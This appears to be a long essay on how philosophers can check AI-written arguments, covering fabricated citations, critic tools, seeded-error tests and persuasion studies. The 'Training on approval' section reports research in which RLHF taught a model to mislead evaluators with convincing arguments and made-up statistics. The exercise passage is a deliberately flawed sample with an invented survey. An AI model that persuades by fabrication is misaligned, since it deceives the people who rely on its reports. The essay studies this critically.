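Kenny Easwaran, who has handled about a dozen suspected AI-written submissions as a journal editor, described two more faults in the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* Some papers set up a formalism and never use it, and some promise an argument they never give. He had found only one of these papers promising enough to send to a referee, and he recognised another only after a referee had commented on it. Daniel Greco, who has also seen such papers as an editor and referee, complained of pages that make almost no point. These reports probably make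 AI-written philosophy look worse than it is, because editors can't count the papers they never suspected.

### Checking an argument step by step

A reader can check an argument in five steps. She rewrites it as numbered premises, tests whether the conclusion follows from them, looks for objections to each premise, applies the argument's principles to new cases, and checks its sources.

The following exercise passage imitates the fluent style of a language model. It contains all seven errors and cites a survey that doesn't exist.

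> People already do dangerous work for money. A deep-sea fisherman risks his life for a higher wage, and nobody thinks his employer wrongs him. Someone who sells a kidney after learning the risks makes the same kind of free choice, and the sale harms nobody else. Critics such as Michael Sandel believe that money corrupts everything it can buy, yet they presumably buy groceries. Sellers don't regret their decision either. Halvorsen and Pryce (2021) found that 94% of kidney sellers in a regulated market were glad they had sold. Every just society should therefore have a legal market in kidneys.

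She begins by writing out the argument:

1. Someone who sells a kidney after learning the risks makes a free choice.
2. The sale harms nobody else.
3. So selling a kidney is permissible.
4. So every just society should have a legal market in kidneys.

Step 3 isn't in the passage, but the author needs something like it to get from one seller's choice to a claim about society. She marks it as her own addition so that she won't later blame the author for it. She leaves the remark about Sandel off the list because the argument would be just as strong without it. The fisherman is harder to place. He seems to be there to make the reader accept a general principle that the passage never states.

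To test validity, she tries to imagine that the premises are true and the conclusion false. Someone who believes that human organs should never be for sale can accept 1 and 2 and reject 3 without contradiction. The step therefore needs another premise, such as "whatever people freely choose to do is permissible if it harms nobody else". This hidden moral premise is the principle that the fisherman example was supposed to support.

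The step from 3 to 4 fails too. In a country where volunteers already donate enough kidneys, selling one might be permissible, but the country wouldn't need a market. Even where kidneys are scarce, a state doesn't have to organise a trade in something just because it is permissible. 4 is therefore a stronger claim than the premises support, so she crosses it out to see whether the argument can at least establish 3.

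Next she challenges the premises one at a time. In premise 1, "free" seems to mean that the seller knows the risks and nobody forces him. A seller with crushing debts can meet that standard. But the hidden principle is most plausible when "free" also means that the person has acceptable alternatives, since many people think it is wrong to profit from someone who has none. She can expose this shift by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs. If no single definition makes every premise plausible, the argument relies on two meanings of the word.

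Premise 2 is a factual claim, and the passage gives no evidence for it. A market might lead some people to stop donating for free, or lead lenders to press debtors to sell, and either would harm others.

The fisherman's employer pays him to catch fish and would prefer him to come home unhurt, whereas the kidney buyer pays for the loss itself. To test whether this difference matters, she imagines an employer who pays a man to have a finger cut off. If that seems worse than the fishing job, the difference may be morally relevant. But surgeons also remove kidneys from unpaid donors, and few people object. So the certain loss of an organ can't be the whole problem, and a critic of the kidney market has to explain why payment makes a moral difference.

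Cooper and colleagues' rating scheme can help her decide how much each objection matters. They score an objection's strength (how well it succeeds against its target) separately from its centrality (how important that target is to the whole text). In one example, a critic attacks a short defence of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The four raters agreed that almost everything in the critique was correct, but it challenged only one of several claimed advantages, and they gave it overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1. In the kidney passage, the misdescription of Sandel is a real error but has low centrality. The shift in the meaning of "free" is much more serious because the whole argument depends on it.

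The fourth step is to test the hidden principle against other cases, which is reflective equilibrium on a small scale. If people may do whatever they freely choose when it harms nobody else, then a man may sell himself into lifelong servitude. A defender can accept this, or she can narrow the principle to exclude sales that destroy the seller's future freedom. If she narrows it, she has to check that the new principle still allows the sale of a kidney and that it isn't just a list of the verdicts she wanted.

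Finally, the researcher checks whether each source exists, whether its author made the claim in question and whether that claim supports the premise. She can't find Halvorsen and Pryce in any database. She can find Sandel's book *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), but it argues that markets corrupt some goods, not all of them, so the sale of groceries is not a counterexample to his argument. The survey wouldn't support the premise even if it were real, because a man can be glad he sold a kidney and still have had no acceptable alternative.

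The researcher checks the sources last because by then she knows which ones the argument depends on. If she plans to publish, she has to open all of them.

### Invented references in medical ethics

In August 2025, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas arguing that the Enhanced Games, a sports competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, would undermine health and ethical standards. In March 2026, a rival journal, *Bioethics*, published a critique by Ognjen Arandjelović. *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson, 2026), written for the Prindle Institute, describes the critique. Arandjelović objected to Demas' reasoning and alleged that some of the references were fabricated and that others didn't support the claims they accompanied. He worried that in medical ethics the language of ethics can "launder factual unreliability".

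Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, added in an editorial that an automated reference check at his own publisher, Wiley, would have stopped the manuscript before it reached any referee. Gibson, who edits another journal, had never seen one journal criticise another so openly over AI.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the article in July because references cited in support of its arguments don't exist, as the journal explained in a notice that appears in Information for Practice's *Retraction* (2026). Demas had told the journal that he wrote the text himself and used generative AI only to understand the sources, but he hadn't verified them adequately. This matters for supervisors because he didn't claim to have delegated the writing or the argument. Researchers who do most of the work themselves can still get invented references from the part they thought was safe to give to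 AI.

It was the journal's second such case in a few weeks. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that the journal had already retracted an article on AI in the pharmaceutical industry by a high school student, its sole author. He too had used AI to find and understand sources without checking them, although the journal also cited evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. Retraction Watch also gives an estimate that one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical research, contains fabricated references.

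An automated check can find references that don't exist more easily than real articles that don't support the claims they are cited for. Arandjelović alleged both faults. Gibson calls Demas' line of argument familiar and not especially controversial, which may partly explain why nobody looked closely. Referees are more likely to open an article's sources when its conclusion surprises them.

Philosophers disagree about what journals should do. Brian Leiter proposed in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (Leiter Reports, 2026) that journals agree on a five-year publishing ban for anyone who submits fraudulent AI-generated citations. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), Schuklenk argued that editors should stop asking who wrote a text, since they can't find out reliably. Schuklenk would instead have them judge the content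 and require a guarantor, a named person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine and accepts the consequences if they aren't.

This resembles the rule at the journal *Ethics* that human authors must answer for every claim and source. A guarantor makes it clear whom to punish, but someone still has to check the sources. Both retracted articles already had a named author who could have acted as guarantor, and their references were still false.

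### What PhilLit verifies

Some philosophers are trying to automate part of that work. Johannes Himmelreich and Marco Meyer have built PhilLit, a free tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude and writes an overview of the philosophical literature on any topic, with an annotated bibliography. They write in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* that PhilLit takes papers only from academic sources such as PhilPapers and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. It then checks every title, author, year and page number against bibliographic databases and deletes any detail it can't confirm. They say a bibliography may therefore have gaps but won't contain fabrications.

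If that is right, PhilLit would have prevented the most embarrassing error in the retracted articles. But the check covers bibliographic details, not the overview's descriptions of what philosophers have argued. Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how accurate or perceptive these descriptions are. They plan two studies in which philosophers will assess reviews of topics they know well.

In the comments, Ian Douglas Rushlau wanted to see results from repeated trials before believing that the safeguards work. Keith Douglas wrote that nobody knows how to eliminate invented content in general, so any fix is at best a statistical patch. Another reader asked about algorithmic bias, and Himmelreich replied that the tool probably has less bias than asking colleagues. The reader accepted that AI can probably correct some human biases, but still feared that the tool would reinforce academic prestige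 by treating a few works as important and the rest as safe to ignore. Dan Dennis asked whether the tool can read articles behind paywalls, which matters because a summary based only on abstracts would miss most of the arguments. Another commenter predicted that authors would cite more works they hadn't read. Himmelreich answered that he has read more since he started using PhilLit.

When Richard Chappell, a supporter, first tried the system, a setup fault left its research agents without one of their search tools, and Claude detected the fault too late to correct it. The agents used other databases instead, and a less curious user might never have known that a tool was missing.

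Many philosophers in the debate argued about whether a philosopher should want to delegate reading, rather than about PhilLit's accuracy. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* describes how a reader had ChatGPT predict the comments, and it predicted that philosophers would mainly assess PhilLit as a tool. Until the validation studies are finished, a cautious user could run PhilLit on a topic she knows and check ten claims from the overview against the ten papers. For an unfamiliar topic, she can use it to decide what to read, as its developers intend.

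### How well people find flaws

Recent experiments suggest that people notice some errors much more readily than others, though none of the experiments below tested readers of moral philosophy. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received flawed AI suggestions for a piece of writing, and some had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each one. When a suggestion contained an invalid inference, the students who rejected it usually named the logical flaw. When one contained a fabrication, their explanations showed limited attention to whether its claims were true. Students who accepted flawed suggestions gave reasons like "stronger evidence". This is a problem for supervisors, because an invented survey looks like stronger evidence until someone tries to find it.

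Some students also rejected bad suggestions for poor reasons. A few wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion they saw, which gave no sign that they had found the flaws.

Readers also seem to be less critical of bad reasoning when they think a person wrote it. In the experiment in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments, some of which contained fallacies. Without a label, they rated the fallacious comments 1.47 points lower on average than the others. The gap was 1.28 points when the comments were labeled as written by AI and 0.42 when they were labeled as written by a human. A researcher should therefore check machine-written paragraphs before pasting them into her own draft, because she and her colleagues may read them less critically once they carry her name.

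### AI critics

Since people miss errors, a supervisor may want to ask a second AI system to look for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites early work, from 2022 and 2024, in which critiques by language models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But the models sometimes invented problems. An invented flaw is much easier to dismiss in code than in a moral argument, because a programmer can run the code.

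Cooper and colleagues give the most direct evidence about philosophy. One of the texts in their dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So he morally ought to marry her.

One critique's objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejects all morality could accept it. The moral claim is hidden in premise 2, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The three human raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight. A supervisor who relied on that model would have correctly concluded that the argument fails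 to get an "ought" from an "is", but been wrong about why.

Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure. They also tested how well many models could rank critiques of the same text, using a measure of error on which a perfect match with their main rater scores 0. Random ranking scored 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080, a little under half as much error. Some of GPT-5's error may reflect the rater's own judgment, and the researchers deliberately added critiques that their best AI judges disagreed about, so everyday performance may be better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, since stronger models generally did better in the test.

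Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

Another approach is to have two AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, and debate outperformed advice from a single system by 10% overall. The improvement was 15.2% for people who began with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed correction. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = .028). The paper also claims that the benefit transferred to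 related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value there was 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for transfer.

Such results are hard to apply to a researcher who already consults a good model. In two studies, *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple ways of helping people judge AI answers in areas where they were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. The assisted groups had no overall advantage. The researchers knew of no published test in which people using a more elaborate method did better than those who simply talked to a leading model.

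All the debate experiments used questions with known answers. In ethics, a researcher can use a critic's objection only after she has checked it herself. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and critique, so checking ten objections would take her about 50 minutes to two and a half hours. She should probably write her own list of objections first, because after reading a fluent critique she may examine only the parts of the argument it criticizes. Her prompt to the critic, like her earlier prompts, should allow it to answer that no step fails.

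### Scoring the skill with seeded errors

To test whether a trainee can find errors, a teacher needs arguments with errors she already knows about. She can insert these "seeded errors" herself, which gives her a small answer key even in ethics. For example, if she changes the meaning of "free" halfway through an argument about kidney sales, she knows the flaw is there whatever she thinks of kidney sales. Medical researchers have used seeded errors to test whether training improves journal referees.

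The test also needs arguments without seeded errors. Otherwise a trainee could get a perfect score by calling everything flawed. Suppose the teacher uses ten flawed arguments and ten sound ones, and a trainee takes one such test before a course and another afterwards:

| | Flawed arguments flagged | Sound arguments flagged | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 14 |
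| After training | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 13 |

After the course, the trainee rejects more of the flawed arguments, but she also rejects most of the sound ones. A teacher who looked only at the flawed arguments would think the course had worked. Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate her ability to tell the two kinds apart from her general level of suspicion.

In this model, each argument seems more or less suspicious to the trainee, and she flags every argument above some threshold. The suspicion levels of sound arguments form a bell curve. Those of flawed arguments form a second bell curve of the same width, centered higher if she has any ability to detect flaws. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is d′. If d′ is 0, she is guessing. If she places her threshold halfway between the peaks, she will classify about 69% of the arguments correctly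 when d′ is 1 and about 84% when it is 2.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the teacher can work out the distance from the proportions the trainee flagged:

d′ = z(proportion of flawed arguments flagged) − z(proportion of sound arguments flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, which has its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(0.5) is 0. Seventy percent lies below 0.52, so z(0.7) is 0.52, and by symmetry z(0.3) is −0.52. Spreadsheet programs have a function that calculates z. Before training, the trainee's score is z(0.7) − z(0.3), which is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05 using unrounded values. After training, it is z(0.9) − z(0.6), which is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03.

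Her ability to tell sound arguments from flawed ones has therefore hardly changed, but her threshold has fallen from 0.52 to −0.25, measured from the peak of the curve for sound arguments. She now flags even arguments that seem slightly less suspicious than a typical sound one. That might be useful if missing a flaw is very harmful and someone else will check the arguments she rejects. But a supervisor who distrusts everything loses most of the benefit of using AI.

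With only ten arguments of each type, luck strongly affects the score. If the trainee had flagged one more flawed argument before training, her d′ would have been 1.37 instead of 1.05. A rough 95% confidence interval for her first score runs from about −0.1 to 2.2, which includes both guessing and excellent performance. With 100 arguments of each type and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.4. Few trainees will read 200 arguments, so a short test is better for evaluating a course from many trainees' combined answers than for ranking individuals. A perfect score is also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged arguments and 1 to each total number of arguments, for every trainee.

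The quality of the test matters as much as its length. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a similar test for AI reviewers, in which a language model inserted contradictions into research papers. People inspected 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. A trainee could learn to spot such awkward passages without learning anything about arguments. The teacher should therefore rewrite the whole passage around each error and ask a colleague whether it reads naturally. She can also make two versions of every argument, one with the error and one without, and give them to different trainees, so that topic and style don't reveal which arguments contain errors.

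Existing datasets are of limited use here. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors in reasoning, but for fields where the right answer is uncontroversial. Cooper and colleagues' dataset includes ethics, and a teacher could ask trainees to rate its critiques and compare their ratings with the experts'. But the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a trainee could score well by recognising who wrote each critique.

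Sound arguments in ethics are harder to produce than flawed ones because, strictly, a sound argument needs true premises, and philosophers won't agree on which arguments have them. The test therefore needs a weaker standard, such as requiring that two specialists who disagree about the conclusion find none of the seven errors in the argument. The instructions should ask whether the argument contains an error of reasoning or reporting, not whether its conclusion is true. A trainee should get credit for a flawed argument only if she identifies the seeded error. Otherwise, the students who kept writing "Not really necessary" would have scored well. If she finds a real error in an argument that the specialists passed, the teacher should correct the answer key.

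## Resisting arguments that read better than they are

Nobody checks every premise of everything they read. When readers don't check, they rely on their impression of how good the argument is, and good prose improves that impression whether or not the argument is sound.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily someone takes in a text. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read ones true. A year later, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh reported a similar effect of rhyme. Readers thought "Woes unite foes" described human behaviour more accurately than "Woes unite enemies", which means the same thing. The effect shrank when the researchers told readers to separate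 what a saying claims from how it sounds.

These experiments used single sentences rather than arguments. Trusting clear prose is also fairly sensible when a person wrote it, because muddled authors often write muddled paragraphs. Clear prose is much weaker evidence of clear thought when a language model wrote it, because the model can write equally smooth prose for a good argument and a bad one.

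### Training on approval

Some ways of training a model may make this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, rewards a model for the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If raters mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, RLHF rewards the model for being convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on tasks with an answer key. In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training on ordinary users' preferences between answers, the model was barely more accurate, but evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often. When the model was wrong, they accepted its answer 70.2% of the time, up from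 46.7% before training. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs after training, up from 29.6%.

The model's arguments changed after the training in ways that matter to a reader of philosophy. Before, an argument sometimes started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, the arguments supported the same answer throughout, and their errors in causal reasoning were subtler. They had included fabricated evidence before the training too, but it was now more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

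Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models misled people far less often. That remedy requires known correct answers, which most questions in ethics lack. The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, because the models are now old and were small even then, the evaluators were short of time, and none of the questions was moral. But the experiment does show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, even if nobody intends it.

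### More claims, more persuasion

Current systems are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had a total of 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated her agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

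| Persuaders | Average effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

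The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

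Listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They also rated the AI systems' arguments about 12 points weaker when the systems had to write short, slow messages. Part of that drop may have been justified, since a short message has less room for good reasons. But people who can't tell true claims from false ones are poor judges of an argument's strength.

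Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion and didn't ask anyone to assess whether the arguments were sound. They also chose the AI's side in advance and told it to persuade by providing information. Asking an AI for an analysis is different, but a philosopher who asks for the strongest case for her thesis gives it nearly the same instruction.

### Ratings of machine-written moral advice

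Several researchers have asked people to compare moral advice from a language model with advice from a person. Danica Dillion and colleagues used the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the study used 50 dilemmas and that the two sets of advice didn't differ significantly in perceived nuance.

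The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone reading quickly may legitimately have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. He saw no reason to trust the average verdict of casual readers over Appiah's. His objection seems right, because "correct" in such a study means that a reader found the advice correct. A reader who prefers smooth, reassuring advice would produce the same result as one who had spotted a flaw in Appiah's reasoning.

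In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate short moral evaluations without knowing the source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those by undergraduates. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style.

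Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They recruited 17 experts (mostly academics, the rest clergy), along with business students and members of the public. Overall, the raters found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, and the result is compatible with a clear preference for either source. Useful advice can also rest on a bad argument. Terwiesch told *Scientific American* that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

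Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked whether AI moral advice changes people's judgments, and whether the reasons it gives are what change them. In one of their dilemmas, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the money. In the first study, 189 people read either altruistic or selfish advice on six such dilemmas. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers that were roughly 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale, even though they rated its quality at an average of 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

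In the second study, 490 people asked an AI adviser about other problems before it advised them on a dilemma. The researchers had secretly told the adviser to give half of them useless answers. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. When the adviser then gave these people normal advice about the dilemma, it persuaded them as much as it persuaded those who had received sensible answers. In the third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

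This is closer to a supervisor's work than the policy conversations were, because the questions were moral. It is also discouraging, since people seem to have followed each piece of advice unless something in it was obviously wrong, which suggests they would miss a subtle flaw. But the participants were members of the public giving quick answers to everyday problems, and a philosopher with a week to study an argument may do much better.

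### Whether expertise protects

In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, then asked readers to pick Dennett's answer to each from a set of five. Experts on his work were right about half the time, against 20% for guessing, while ordinary participants did little better than chance. Eva and colleagues cite the result as a sign that AI can already imitate analytic philosophers. But readers only had to identify Dennett's answer. A model can copy his vocabulary and favourite comparisons in an argument he would have thought terrible, and an expert can pick out his real answer without finding anything wrong with the other four.

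Experiments by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman provide more direct evidence on bias. They gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a man in front of it. The order shouldn't matter, but in 2012 they reported that it affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and that it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. In 2015, they reported that describing the same outcome in terms of people saved or people who would die also influenced philosophers' verdicts. Specialists in ethics did no better, and neither did people who waited before answering and thought about how else the case could be described.

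Regina Rini replied in 2015 that the test was unfair to philosophers because they already knew the standard cases and principles. She argued that they therefore weren't performing the same task as other people, and that failing it didn't show they lacked expertise. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann then tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. They reported in 2022 that the experts were subject to some of the biases but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

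All these experiments tested verdicts on cases. A philosopher may be swayed by the order of two trolley stories and still be excellent at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. Her training is mostly in the second skill, which the experiments didn't measure. They do suggest that she shouldn't assume her reaction to a vivid example is unaffected by how a system presented it. If a machine-written essay describes an easy case first and then claims that a hard case is just like it, she can read the hard case first and see whether she reacts the same way.

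Ordinary knowledge of a subject helps people resist persuasion only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The more knowledgeable group were well-informed members of the public, not specialists.

### What a convincing case is worth

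Eric Schwitzgebel thinks an expert's decision to write something is evidence that it deserves attention, and that her choice of words is also evidence of this. Daily Nous quotes him as saying that an expert's phrasing reflects sensitivities she may not know she has. He doubts that she can add these later by approving a machine's draft, because someone who nods along as she reads can easily accept a word that is only roughly right.

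An example with invented figures shows how much an argument's source could matter. Suppose our researcher considers 100 moral views, 50 of them true, and asks an AI system to argue for each. It makes a convincing case for 90% of the true views and 60% of the false ones, so she finds 45 true views and 30 false ones convincing. If all she knows about a view is that the system made a convincing case for it, the probability that the view is true is 45 out of 75, or 60%. The probability was 50% before she read the system's five polished pages, so they should hardly have changed her mind.

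Now suppose that a human author makes a convincing case for only 50% of the true views and 10% of the false ones. The researcher finds 25 true views and 5 false ones convincing, so a convincing case raises the probability that a view is true to 25 out of 30, or 83%. The human author is much worse at defending true views in this example, but her success is better evidence because she rarely succeeds with false ones.

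The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

probability after a convincing case = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior probability that a view is true, t is the proportion of true views for which the source makes a convincing case, and f is the same proportion for false views. When p is 50%, only the ratio of t to f matters. This ratio is 1.5 for the system and 5 for the author.

By the same figures, the system fails to convince her of 5 of the true views and 20 of the false ones, so when it argues poorly for a view, the probability that the view is true falls to 20%. If a source can argue well for almost anything, a bad argument from it is stronger evidence against a view than a good argument is for one.

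The figures depend on the researcher's reactions as well as the system's abilities, so she can change them by reading better. If she learns to reject two thirds of the convincing cases for false views without rejecting any of those for true ones, f falls from 60% to 20%, and a convincing case now raises the probability that a view is true to 82%. If she instead rejects half of everything that used to convince her, the proportions fall to 45% and 30%. Their ratio is still 1.5, so a convincing case again raises the probability only to 60%.

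She also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. Ten convincing essays by one system aren't independent, because the same features of the system probably produced all ten. If she treated them as independent, the formula would take her from 50% to about 98%.

If Schwitzgebel's argument is used this way, its weak point is the 10%. Consequentialists and deontologists have both written books that convince intelligent readers, and at least one of the two views is false. Human philosophers can therefore be very good at defending falsehoods, and they have professional reasons to defend surprising ones. If the author's two proportions were 50% and 40%, her convincing case would raise the probability only to 56%, less than the machine's would. Nobody knows the real proportions for either the author or the machine, because measuring them would require knowing which views are true. This objection doesn't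 affect Schwitzgebel's own claim, which is only that human authorship is evidence that a view is worth thinking about.

In the comments on Daily Nous, Dale Miller raised a different objection. He agreed that authorship helps him decide whether to read an unpublished paper he finds online. But he considers publication in *Ethics* such strong evidence in a paper's favour that he no longer cares much who wrote it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any referee. Miller conceded that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but said that an unknown human may have little advantage over a machine.

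Eva and colleagues offer a case that supports Miller. Bob writes an excellent paper in his sleep and tells the journal that he did. They expect most readers to agree that the journal should publish it, because how he produced it doesn't affect its quality. This is convincing if the editors can tell that the paper is excellent. If it only seems excellent to them, they have reason to check it again, because nobody thought about it while writing it.

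Another commenter described losing this evidence. When a passage by a human author was hard to follow, the commenter used to assume that it made sense and was worth the struggle. With passages by Claude, the commenter no longer knew whether there was anything to understand.

### Testing the countermeasures

The researcher can write down her own view before reading the system's, but the experiments give some reason to doubt that this protects her against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants all rated the proposal just before the conversation, and 48% of those who had opposed it supported it after talking to an AI system. In Landes and colleagues' second study, people also gave a judgment before the advice, and it changed by an average of 18.5 points. Neither experiment included people who skipped the first rating, so rating first may have helped a little, but a number on a scale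 clearly isn't enough. A written reason may be more useful. If the researcher has written "the couple owe the child more than a slight surplus of good" and later changes her mind, she can check whether the system answered that reason or only gave her many others.

Reducing the text to bare premises removes most of what makes prose attractive. This is the real advice that GPT-4o wrote for the man with the laptop, reduced to a list:

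1. Selling online brings in $100 more.
2. The extra money would be useful.
3. The uncle will probably understand.
4. So sell the laptop online.

The original has phrases like "a fair market opportunity", and a reader may finish it without noticing that the promise is missing, but the omission is hard to miss in the list. The altruistic advice also looks weaker there. It includes the unsupported psychological prediction that the uncle's gratitude will bring more joy than the money ever could, and keeping the promise might be right even if that prediction is false. Reducing a text to its premises takes skill, though. A careless reader can leave out a premise that is in the text, and a generous one can add a missing premise and then give the text credit for it. The researcher should do the reduction herself, because a system asked to do it may fix the argument without saying so.

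She can also ask the system for an equally good case for the opposite view. She should, because in Landes and colleagues' experiments GPT-4o wrote both sets of advice and people moved towards whichever they read. Take the invented figures again, and suppose that how convincing she finds one case doesn't affect how convincing she finds the other. If only the case for the view convinces her, the probability that the view is true rises to 86%, because that happens with 18 of the 50 true views and only 3 of the 50 false ones. If both cases convince her, which happens with 54 of the 100 views, the probability stays at 50% and she has no reason to favour either side. If she had read only the first case, she would have given each of those 54 views a 60% probability.

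The test can mislead her if the system argues better for one side because its developers trained it to favor that side. A poor case for the opposite view then reflects the training rather than the merits of the view. She can try another developer's system or write the opposite case herself.

The evidence for waiting is mixed. Of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, 2,782 answered the questions again five to ten months later. By then the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A researcher who waits that long before publishing a view will therefore have lost most of the effect of the conversation. But sound arguments probably fade too, and she can forget an argument without finding a flaw in it. A short wait may do nothing, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found with their moral cases. It makes more sense to wait a few days and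 then try to state the argument without looking at the text. If she remembers being convinced but can't say by what, she should go back to the premises before she relies on the conclusion.

A limit on length may work better than waiting. The restricted AI systems lost about 4 points of persuasive effect when they had to write about 50 words every minute and a half. The researchers changed length and speed together, so either could have caused the drop, but a supervisor can easily limit length by asking for one objection at a time in no more than 50 words. She then has to consider each objection before the next arrives. Some will be too short to be fair to their defenders, and she can ask for more detail on those.

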